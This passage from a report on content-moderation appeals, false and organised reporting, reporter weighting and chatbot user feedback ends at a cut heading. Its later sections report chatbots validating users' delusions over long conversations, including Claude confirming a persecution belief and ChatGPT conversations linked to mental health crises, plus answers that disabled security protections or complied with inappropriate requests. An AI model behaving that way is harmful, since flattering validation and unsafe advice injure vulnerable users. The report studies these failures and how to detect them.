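HateAid tested five platforms and followed its reports through both stages. It filed 134 internal complaints about posts that platforms had left up, and won 24% of them in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

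HateAid also brought 50 cases before four out-of-court bodies. Half were still undecided after at least 90 days. The Maltese body ADROIT had decided none of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR had decided one of 14. Of the 25 decided cases, the bodies confirmed the content was illegal in 20, rejected one, and closed four because the content was already gone. Platforms removed the content in about two thirds of the cases where the body had asked them to. After all these steps, 43% of the 301 posts that HateAid originally reported were still online.

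### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the platform overturns its original decision. Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA provides to a platform's own error rate, but it can fall without the platform making fewer errors. Facebook upheld 37.5% of HateAid's complaints in 2024 and only 6% in 2025. It also removed a smaller share of the posts HateAid reported at the first stage in 2025, so the lower reversal rate probably means that more mistakes remained after both reviews. The number of complaints was small, but a company could produce the same pattern at any scale by rejecting every appeal, which would bring its reversal rate to zero.

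The second problem is that most people never appeal. Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions, users appeal 20,000 of them, and the platform reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 6,000 out of 20,000, or 30%. If all of the reversals corrected real mistakes, they reveal errors in 0.6% of all decisions. Nobody knows how many of the other 980,000 decisions were wrong:

| Error rate among decisions nobody appealed | Errors nobody appealed | Total, with the 6,000 reversals | Share of all decisions |
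|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 15,800 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 104,000 | 10.4% |

The reversal rate is 30% in every row. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so applying the 30% to everyone else would be a mistake. But some people with a good case don't appeal, because they never received a decision, didn't know they could challenge it, or didn't think it was worth the effort.

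A random sample fills most of this gap. The platform could draw 2,000 of the 980,000 decisions at random and give them to experienced reviewers who do not know the original outcome. If the reviewers found 60 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about 0.75 percentage points, or roughly 22,000 to 37,000 errors that nobody appealed. At the middle of that range, appeals would have uncovered only about one in six of the platform's known and estimated mistakes.

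The platform should also sample the 14,000 appeals it rejected, since HateAid's experience suggests that some of them were justified. It should sample removals separately from decisions to leave content up. If only 5% of decisions were removals, a single sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 removals, too few for a precise estimate. In random checks, reviewers do not hear from the people involved. An appeal can supply context that is missing from the post, so a platform needs both random checks and appeals.

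The DSA treats reversals and errors as separate quantities. Article 15 requires companies to publish the number of decisions they reversed after complaints and, separately, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools.

### Appeals against an AI company

Chatbot users might want to appeal against a ban, a refusal to answer, or the company's rejection of a safety report. AI companies' appeals processes are most developed for bans. Anthropic lets banned users file a form and lets members of a suspended organisation request a review, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Users who think Anthropic warned them by mistake can send an email. OpenAI accepts appeals against account deactivations and warnings, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*.

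Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives figures for the first half of 2026, which can be compared with those Anthropic published for the previous six months:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

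Bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026, or its staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The percentages are approximate because some appeals may have been pending when the period ended. A random check of the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed would help determine which explanation is right. The check should separate bans by reason, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful use, such as signing up from a country it does not serve.

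The two companies' appeals pages do not mention refusals. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a sedative and it refuses. She can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but she receives no notice of a decision that she could appeal. A developer could add a button for disputing a refusal and have a person check the conversation against the company's rules. The result would come too late for the nurse, but many successful disputes about similar questions would show that the model refuses them too often.

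On its own, such a button would push the developer towards leniency, because people rarely complain about a dangerous answer that pleased them. The developer would also need to check a random sample of the answers its model did give.

An appeal could also help when a company rejects a safety report. Suppose a reviewer dismisses the complaint from the man with epilepsy because the chatbot's six-day schedule ended with a line about consulting a doctor. His sister, the nurse, could explain in an appeal why that line does not make the schedule safe, but only if someone tells them that the complaint was dismissed.

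OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will tell people "as appropriate" whether their report led to enforcement action. It says users can appeal action taken against them, but does not mention appeals by people whose reports the company rejected. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints, but says the company will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share.

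EU law may not close this gap. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, but in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is also partly a platform, mainly because users can publish customised versions of it. Even if so, the right to appeal might not cover a complaint about an ordinary private answer.

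OpenAI already accepts that Article 20 covers some of its decisions. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through its internal complaint system. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise treats only some features of Claude.ai as within the DSA's scope.

If an outside body took on a dispute about a chatbot's answer, it would need the conversation. The man with epilepsy could agree to share his, but the company would have to keep a copy until the case ended, along with a record of the model version and the reviewer's reasons. Otherwise the case could end in a default decision, as most disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts do, and nobody would have established whether the answer was dangerous.

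## How false and organised reports are detected

Some of the reports that platforms reject are unfounded, sent by mistake, out of dislike or as part of a plan. Platforms need to tell these cases apart, because a penalty that deters someone organising false reports also scares off someone who misread a rule.

### Mistakes, objections and grudges

A person who reports a post because they misread it or misunderstood a rule gains nothing from the report. Reviewing it takes a few minutes, and a clearer reporting form is a better way to address such mistakes than punishment.

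Other people flag posts because they disagree with them. Shim and Jhaver note that some users treat the flag as a way to express a social or political objection. The post may also come down as a result. These reports mainly make the reviewer's decision harder, because the sender often sincerely believes that the post is harmful and describes it in the language of the rules. A heated topic can attract thousands of these reports without anyone organising them. Chatbots get the same kind of complaint when, for example, someone presses thumbs-down on an accurate answer about vaccines.

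Some users report a particular person because they hold a grudge and want the platform to punish them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for a defeat. The target has to appeal to undo a wrongful penalty, so these reports create work for appeals as well as for review.

Reviewers can sometimes recognise a malicious report from its text. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes how the advocacy group WAM! collected reports of harassment. Some people used its form to make false accusations, and their reports tended to contain stereotyped stories, wordplay and joke names. These clues are less useful now that anyone can use an AI model to write a serious, plausible complaint.

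Deliberate misuse of reporting may be fairly rare where nobody organises it. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) studied 10 million abuse reports from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers. Users could file unlimited reports and faced no penalty for false ones. Human inspectors checked the reports, and users who filed more also had more upheld, with a correlation of 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for those about answers. Kayes and colleagues conclude that users were not, in general, exploiting the system.

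The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the correlation would have been a perfect 1 even if inspectors had rejected exactly half of every user's reports. But the result is still evidence against the idea that a few heavy users were filing many worthless reports.

### Organised reporting

Members of a group report the same target together because they expect many reports to achieve what one would not. This strains triage because many reports arriving at once make a post look urgent. It is most dangerous where software removes a post once the number of reports passes a threshold. Meta calls this "mass reporting" and reserves "brigading" for organised commenting and harassment.

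In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to get them removed from Facebook. The network's members submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, according to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake profiles would have missed many of them. Vietnam's government said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim that Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* calls false. Earlier that year, Facebook had closed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, which urged its members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters interview in BusinessWorld.

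Meta has since found similar operations in Indonesia and Bolivia. It dismantled a mass-reporting network in Indonesia in 2022, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes how people linked to Bolivia's government and ruling party combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress the opposition.

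Organised reports can also be true. Zhang and colleagues cite research on fans who coordinated in public on the Chinese network Weibo to remove posts that criticised their favourite celebrities, and on Taylor Swift fans who reported sexual deepfakes of her on X. The deepfakes were real violations. A platform can tell from signs of coordination that reports are not independent of each other, but a reviewer still has to look at the post to find out whether the reports are right.

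A group that organises false reports has no public post to get removed when a chatbot's answers are private, but its members might instead rate answers to change the model.

### Reports written with AI

The best-documented case of a project receiving large numbers of AI-written reports is curl, free data-transfer software used in phones, cars and televisions. Its small security team has to check every vulnerability claim that strangers send, much as an AI company has to check safety reports.

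In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) described the problem as leader of the project that received the reports. Since 2019, the project had paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", fluent text about problems that did not exist, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At a 5% success rate, the team therefore spent 30 to 240 hours on review for each genuine vulnerability, while the sender of a false report might spend a few minutes on a prompt.

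The reward made that gamble attractive. LWN, a free-software news site, reported from a talk by Stenberg that payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The project first tried gentler measures, such as requiring people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

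The slop then almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Removing the money probably helped, but AI tools improved during the same months, so it is hard to say how much.

The accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months involved AI, and that they were typically correct but far too long. AI tools, like human reporters, still struggled to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had chosen to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 14 November 2026 that the team had so far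 confirmed five and considered almost all the rest to be just bugs.

A filter for false reports would not help much with that workload, so since 26 October the team has asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can then read about those flaws before a fix reaches users. Stenberg accepts this risk in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) because the most serious reports stay private. An AI company could not easily do the same, because complaints about chatbots often contain private conversations.

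Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit copyright and Digital Services Act (DSA) notice systems. But curl's experience suggests that signs of AI authorship are a poor test of whether a report is true, and that evidence a reviewer can check is a better one. Many of the AI-written reports curl receives now include a short program that triggers the fault. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the full conversation with the model's version.

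### Why counting flags fails

Suppose that 1% of posts on a platform break its rules, and that a typical reporter flags 60% of the violating posts they read and 10% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 posts, 1,000 are violations and 99,000 are innocent. If the same reporters read all of them, the posts that every one of those reporters flags divide as follows:

| Who flags the post | Violating posts | Innocent posts | Chance that a flagged post is a violation |
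|---|---|---|---|
| One reporter | 600 | 9,900 | 5.7% |
| Two independent reporters | 360 | 990 | 26.7% |
| Three independent reporters | 216 | 99 | 68.6% |
| Three reporters acting as one | 600 | 9,900 | 5.7% |

A single flag is weak evidence because innocent posts are common. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of a violation by six, which is 60% divided by 10%. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after three flags they are 216 to 99, a probability of about 69%. If two friends copy the first person's choice of target, their flags add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 6%.

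Even 6% may be too high for a hostile group, because that figure is right only if whoever chose the target judged the post as carefully as an ordinary reporter would. If the group flags everything a certain activist writes, its flags carry no information about the content, and the probability stays at 1% whether three people join in or 3,000.

Popularity also distorts the count. If 30 of these typical reporters read an innocent post, it will collect three flags on average. A platform therefore needs to know how many people saw a post to interpret how many flagged it.

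Yahoo Answers had the same problem with busy users, who collected more flags because they posted more. Moderators had suspended only a little over half of the 1% of users with the most flags. Kayes and colleagues then subtracted the number of upheld flags they would expect for someone who posted that much. Moderators had suspended about 64% of the top 1% on this adjusted score. Neither measure found the roughly 40% of suspended users who had never received a flag. Kayes and colleagues treated the site's suspensions as correct, but flags probably contributed to some of them, so even these weak results probably overstate how well flag counts identify users who should be suspended.

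### Weighting reporters by their record

A platform can give more weight to reports from more reliable reporters. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) showed how to do this without knowing in advance which reporters are reliable or which posts are bad.

In one model, every item is either good or bad, and raters give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Each rater is right with a fixed probability, which the platform does not know, and raters err independently. The platform needs to know of only one person who is right more than half the time.

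The algorithm starts with a table of ratings, where a thumbs-up is +1 and a thumbs-down is −1. For every pair of items, it multiplies each rater's two ratings and adds up the results across raters. Two items of the same quality tend to get a positive total, because competent raters rate them alike, while a good item and a bad one tend to get a negative total. The algorithm then finds the split of items into two groups that best fits these totals, using the signs in the main eigenvector of the matrix of totals.

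That division doesn't reveal which group is the bad one. The algorithm settles this by choosing the labelling that agrees better with the known rater. It can then estimate every rater's accuracy, *p*, from how often their ratings match the result, and weight their votes on new items by

weight = ½ × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.20, so the better rater outvotes five of the weaker ones. A rater who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is wrong 90% of the time gets −1.10, so their votes count towards the opposite answer.

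Ghosh and colleagues proved that the method tolerates a small share of colluding raters, but the guarantee weakens quickly as that share grows. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, the proven limit allows one colluder per 100 honest raters to add up to 24 percentage points to the share of misjudged items. With two per 100, the limit is 48 points, which is close to guessing. These are worst cases, and real attacks may do much less damage. A group can also rate honestly for months to earn trust and then lie about one item. The method can withstand this if the group is small compared with the combined competence of the honest raters.

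The model suits thumbs ratings better than report buttons. It assumes that an item's quality doesn't affect whether someone rates it, but people press a report button because they think something is wrong. It also needs several people to rate the same item, so a chatbot developer would have to show the same answers to several people or treat each group of similar answers as one item.

A simpler method is to score each reporter by how often reviewers have upheld their reports. To keep one early result from deciding the score, the platform can start everyone with an imaginary record of ten reports, three of them upheld. A newcomer then starts at 30% and drops only to 27% after one rejection. Someone with 18 of 20 real reports upheld would score 70%, and someone with none of 20 upheld would score 10%. The platform should keep separate scores for different kinds of harm, because otherwise a group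 could earn trust by reporting obvious spam and then use it against a political opponent.

### Linked accounts and repeated reviews

Weights based on past behaviour do little against a crowd of new or previously honest accounts. For those, the platform can look for links between the reporters, such as shared devices, identical wording or a burst of reports within minutes. It can then discount the reports according to how strongly they are linked. Survey statisticians use a formula that works as a rough guide:

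effective number = number of reports / (1 + (number of reports − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2 between reports, a thousand reports count for about as much as five independent ones, and another thousand would add almost nothing. The platform should still review the post, because the formula would discount the reports from Taylor Swift's fans just as heavily, even though those fans were right.

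Platforms can also require a person to review flagged content before it is removed. On Yahoo Answers, inspectors checked reported content before deleting it. But human review alone does not stop mass reporting if every report triggers a new review. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing an innocent post, and any one reviewer can remove it. With 20 independent reviews, the chance of removal is 64%. With 100, it is over 99%.

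Meta applies its first decision to duplicate notices, which keeps the risk at 5% however many people complain. The platform then needs a way to reopen the case when a later notice brings new evidence.

### Limits and penalties

Rate limits stop one person from taking up all of a team's time. In October 2026, curl limited each contributor to two open proposed code changes in response to a surge in AI-assisted submissions, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. A limit does little against someone with many accounts, and it can hurt a victim of mass harassment, who may have hundreds of abusive messages to report. Letting people report many messages in one submission would reduce that harm.

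Article 23 of the EU's DSA, in Prighter's copy, also requires online platforms to stop processing notices and complaints from people or organisations that often submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must give a warning first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period. The platform must assess each case individually, considering how many unfounded notices or complaints the sender submitted, what share of the sender's total they made up, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the sender intended. According to the law's preamble, "manifestly" means that a layperson could see the problem without any substantive analysis, so a notice that a reviewer rejects only after careful thought should not count against its sender.

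Much organised abuse falls outside Article 23. The article covers appeals and notices of illegal content, but not reports that a post breaks a platform's own rules, which are far more numerous. It also applies only to people who frequently send unfounded notices, so it would not cover a thousand people who each send one.

The largest known count of such suspensions, from Maynard's compilation, is YouTube's 1.5 million in six months, all for unfounded appeals. That is more than 8,000 suspensions a day, or about one for every five complaints YouTube recorded. YouTube probably could not have assessed each case individually at that rate unless software made most of the assessments.

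### The cost to newcomers and minorities

Penalties and scores can silence people whose reports are right. Suppose a woman from a small minority keeps flagging a slur that most reviewers do not recognise. The reviewers reject her reports, her score falls, and her next report waits longer, even if it concerns a threat.

Something like this may have happened on Community Notes, where volunteers on X write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In September 2022, X began to tie volunteers' standing, including their right to write notes, to whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on each note. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared behaviour before and after the change. The share of raters aligned with the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial topics received relatively fewer notes. Among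 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's outlook and how the rater judged it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as evidence that raters began to vote for the expected winner. But Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, in the middle of the period, and the shift may instead reflect changes in who took part and how after the purchase. They found that existing raters shifted more than new ones, which favours their explanation but does not rule out the other.

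One proposed method rewards raters for consistency instead of agreement. It first estimates how generous each rater is, how good each note is, and how well the two fit ideologically. It then gives more weight to raters whose ratings differ from what these estimates predict by small, stable amounts, so a person can disagree with the majority every time and keep their influence. The method predicted ratings better than X's own, but this does not prove that it would withstand an attack, since a disciplined group can also be very consistent.

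Agreement with the majority is also a doubtful way to judge reporters when a few people cast most of the votes. On Community Notes, 20% of raters produced 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters were also the most prone to political bias, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). A platform can avoid this problem by scoring reporters against careful reviews of a random sample of cases, with reviewers who include people who know the language and slang of the groups concerned.

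New accounts are harder to handle. If a platform distrusts them, it ignores people who report only once, when something serious happens, but if it trusts them, anyone with a bad record can start again under a new name, as curl's banned reporters could. Stenberg considered charging a fee, refundable for a proper report, but thought it too hostile for an open project. A fee would also deter people with little money.

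Doing nothing about false reports also silences people. The Vietnamese network targeted activists, and participants in Shim and Jhaver's experiment asked platforms to protect users from false flags. The damage from scoring depends largely on how the platform uses the scores. If a low score only moves a routine report down the queue, the sender waits longer. If it blocks all the sender's reports, the platform may never learn of a real danger. Reports of threats to life should therefore bypass the scores. A reviewer should promptly read the complaint from the man with epilepsy, even if he has never reported anything before, because it describes dangerous medical advice.

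## What chatbot users tell developers, and what they leave out

Anyone who sees a post on a social platform can report it, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader. The man with epilepsy had a sister who saw the reply, but in most conversations nobody except the user can report a problem.

Users may also be delighted with a chatbot that is harming them. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong with the chatbot, although the senders were not complaining. The New York Times, which published the article, later found nearly 50 people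 who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. When the emails arrived, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Harm in a chat can build up over weeks. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied some conversations in which Claude confirmed, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, a user's belief in a plot against them, and the user treated each confirmation as proof. When a chat risked distorting someone's beliefs, the risk usually grew as the chat went on. A single answer from the middle may look merely supportive, so a reviewer needs the whole conversation to see the problem.

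### What each channel tells a developer

Users reach developers in several ways, and each leaves something out:

| Channel | What the developer learns | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked the answer | The reason, and whether the answer was true or safe |
| Report form with tick-boxes | The type of complaint | The details of the case |
| Written comment | What the user thinks went wrong | Anything the user did not notice |
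| Support message | What happened afterwards, and an address for questions | The conversation, unless the user attaches it |
| App-store review | How satisfied the user is with the app in general | The conversation and the model's version |
| Public post | Problems that other users recognise, sometimes with screenshots | The full conversation and a private way to ask about it |
| Next message in the chat | Where the user corrected the model or asked again | What the user thought of the final answer |

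In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's interface as it was in May 2023, when users could give feedback through buttons, tick-boxes and a comment window. Users who requested a second answer also saw a prompt to rate it as better than the first, worse or the same. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini offered similar features. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this design encourages quick, individual judgements of the model's performance and discourages group feedback or discussion among users. If 30 pupils at one school get the same bad advice, for example, each can click a button, but the buttons give the school no way to show that the 30 reports are connected.

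OpenAI also accepts reports about shared chats and about GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish. These reports work much like flags on a social platform, because people other than the creator can see the content. Meta's chatbot has the usual thumbs up and down, and users can also press on an answer to add a heart.

When a user rates a Claude response, Anthropic receives the conversation along with the rating. The company keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time but keeps rated ones longer, which is why Sharma and colleagues could study more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The conversation gives Anthropic much more information than the rating alone, but it may include what the user said about a marriage or an illness before the chatbot said something dangerous. People with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing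 to send them, and a form that let them choose which part to share would reduce that reluctance.

### How often people respond

Published rates range from one answer in a thousand to a third of conversations, mainly because researchers count different things:

| Conversations | What the researchers counted | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | A heart on an answer | About 0.1% of answers |
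| Google's internal coding assistant | A thumbs rating | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Google's internal coding assistant | Positive or negative feeling in the user's next message | About 8% of turns |
| 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations | Written feedback that software detected | 3.9% of conversations |
| 223 conversations with various chatbots | Corrections, rephrasings, requests for clarification and thanks | 35% of conversations |

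The first figure comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The two Google figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which followed 372 professional software developers for nine weeks. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and rated about 200 answers, or roughly one rating for every two developers. They were fairly regular users, since the study excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer.

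A model then searched the same users' messages for expressions of feeling, such as thanks for a working fix or an angry demand to try again. It found them in more than 13 times as many turns as had button feedback. Human readers agreed with its labels 75% of the time. Negative conversations averaged about ten turns, positive ones six and neutral ones four, so length alone might help an analyst find people who are struggling.

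The ChatGPT figure comes from *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). Part of the gap between 3.9% and 35% comes from the choice of conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out conversations in which the user asked one question and left, because such a user cannot comment on the answer in the chat. In a collection of a million conversations, about 334,000 were long enough to include, and software marked feedback in 115,000 of those, which is 34% of the longer conversations but only 12% of the whole collection.

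How often users give feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* counts a request to label a chart's y-axis, for example, as feedback, because the first chart did not fully satisfy the user. The researchers found such feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 randomly chosen conversations. By that standard, nearly everyone gives feedback, though most of it only steers the chatbot towards what the user wanted.

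These rates cover good answers as well as bad ones, so none of them is the reporting rate for harm. But they show how little explicit feedback a company could receive. If a chatbot gave 8,000 dangerous answers about medicines in a month, and people rated them as often as Google's developers rated code, the company would receive 48 ratings, some of them thumbs-up.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a rare comparison of a chatbot's errors with users' responses. In a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, researchers had marked 48 errors by the chatbot and 11 pieces of user feedback. If each piece concerned a different error, users responded to fewer than one error in four, even though typing a reply took almost no effort. Users may behave differently with today's models, and the share would probably be lower for errors they could not recognise.

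### Who responds and who stays silent

Satisfied users mostly leave without saying so. Positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), and in the Google study negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Users have a practical reason to send corrections rather than thanks, since a correction may get them a better answer. Written feedback therefore over-represents failures that users noticed and still hoped to fix in the same chat. Users who have given up on the chatbot mostly stay silent, as satisfied users do.

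Hearts have a different bias. Han and colleagues found that people give them more often in conversations where they bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing, and often use them to end a chat warmly. Refusals rarely get hearts, even correct ones. A developer who used hearts to compare two models could easily prefer the one that refused less.

Written praise can also be misleading as a safety signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found people praising the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused, and people encouraging it to go further with harmful tasks. Complaints, however, did not come mainly from people who had asked for something forbidden, since refusals made up less than 3% of the answers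 in every group the researchers examined and were no more common before negative feedback.

Many people who want to complain give the developer little detail. Typical feedback in *Feedback by Design* was as short as "wrong". To find out why, the researchers interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers. One is verifiability: a user who can't check an answer can't explain what is wrong with it. The researchers then built a version of the interface with six aids to feedback, and the 20 people who tested it gave more frequent and more useful feedback than they did in ChatGPT. These people knew they were in a study, however, so the test doesn't show how many would give feedback in everyday use.

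Researchers know little about the age, sex or occupation of the people who send ratings. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, more than three quarters were under 35 and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited them through AI forums, their own social media accounts and a paid survey site, so these figures probably reflect where they recruited as much as who sends ratings.

The group of users who respond can also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in Anthropic's ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The data could not separate three possible explanations. New models came out at about the time of the sharp rise. Users may also have become more willing to confide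 in a chatbot. Finally, as models improve, people have fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same.

### Complaints in the user's own words

Feedback inside the conversation is plentiful, but it takes some interpretation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the 223 conversations in their 2024 study and found 101 pieces of feedback:

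| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained it | 18 |
| Called the answer wrong without explaining | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the chatbot | 9 |

Only 31 of the 101 told the chatbot that it had made a mistake, and 18 explained it. Most commonly, the user simply asked again, so an analyst has to guess whether the first answer was wrong, unclear or an answer to a badly worded question.

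Software makes many errors when it looks for feedback in conversations. The tool that produced the count of 115,000 conversations marked 134 passages in the hand-labelled sample. Of these, 58 were real feedback, and the tool missed another 43. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some of the false alarms debatable. Even so, a safety team that relied on this tool would have reviewed more passages that were not feedback than passages that were, and would have missed about two-fifths of the real feedback.

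Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the feedback in users' messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes it as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. In a 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame part of the noise on the AI judges that score the results, because they often fail to recognise a corrected answer.

In their reply, they also tested one model as a judge of corrected and uncorrected answers. The model picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the fault unaided, but 72% of the time when it would have needed the user's complaint. A developer that uses its own model to screen complaints may therefore dismiss more of the complaints it most needs, those about faults the model can't detect by itself.

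### What people describe on Reddit

Some people post their complaints on public forums instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. They gathered 28,058 top-ranking posts and 348,231 comments from 51 forums. They removed duplicates, posts that named none of the chatbots and comments of ten words or fewer, which left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

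A language model picked out descriptions of problems and sorted them into seven categories from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. On a test set of 200 entries that the researchers had labelled themselves, it chose the right category 87% of the time. The 32,302 problems it found divide as follows:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Invented sources, misunderstood requests |
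| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | Confusing design that hides what the product can do |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Outages, tricks that bypass safety rules |
| Safe | 6.4% | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence |
| Fair | 4.5% | Stereotypes about gender, race or illness |
| Privacy | 3.9% | Use of chats for training without consent |
| Explainable | 1.2% | Answers with no visible reasoning |

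Performance failures were the most common complaint about every chatbot, but the other complaints varied. Compared with the overall pattern, complaints about ChatGPT more often concerned safety and fairness, those about Claude security and resilience (especially unstable service), and those about Gemini privacy. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was even more skewed towards privacy complaints than Gemini, and also drew more complaints than expected about security and transparency.

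Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every comment were independent. But people in a Reddit thread reply to each other and pile on to a popular grievance, so the statistical test makes the differences look more certain than they are. Sorting errors could also distort the small categories. At 87% accuracy, about 4,200 of the problems would be in the wrong category, twice as many as the safety category contains.

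The percentages are shares of complaints and don't measure how often each problem happens. Reddit posts don't show how many conversations went well, and the study started from top-ranking posts, which other readers had voted up. Some comments describe news stories or tricks that people tried for fun. Li and colleagues also note that Reddit may under-represent older people and those who don't speak English.

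Differences in users' willingness to post could make the rarer of two problems look more common. Suppose 6,000 people lose work in an outage and 10% post about it on Reddit, while 60,000 people become dependent on a chatbot and 0.1% post about that. Reddit would have 600 posts about the outage and 60 about dependence, although dependence affected ten times as many people.

Posts are better evidence that a problem exists. One user described how ChatGPT suggested turning off a browser security feature across a whole website without mentioning the danger. A developer can try to reproduce that from a single post. Users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude also wrote on Reddit that the companies had not answered their feedback and support emails, which may be why some users complained publicly.

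### Allan Brooks tries to file a report

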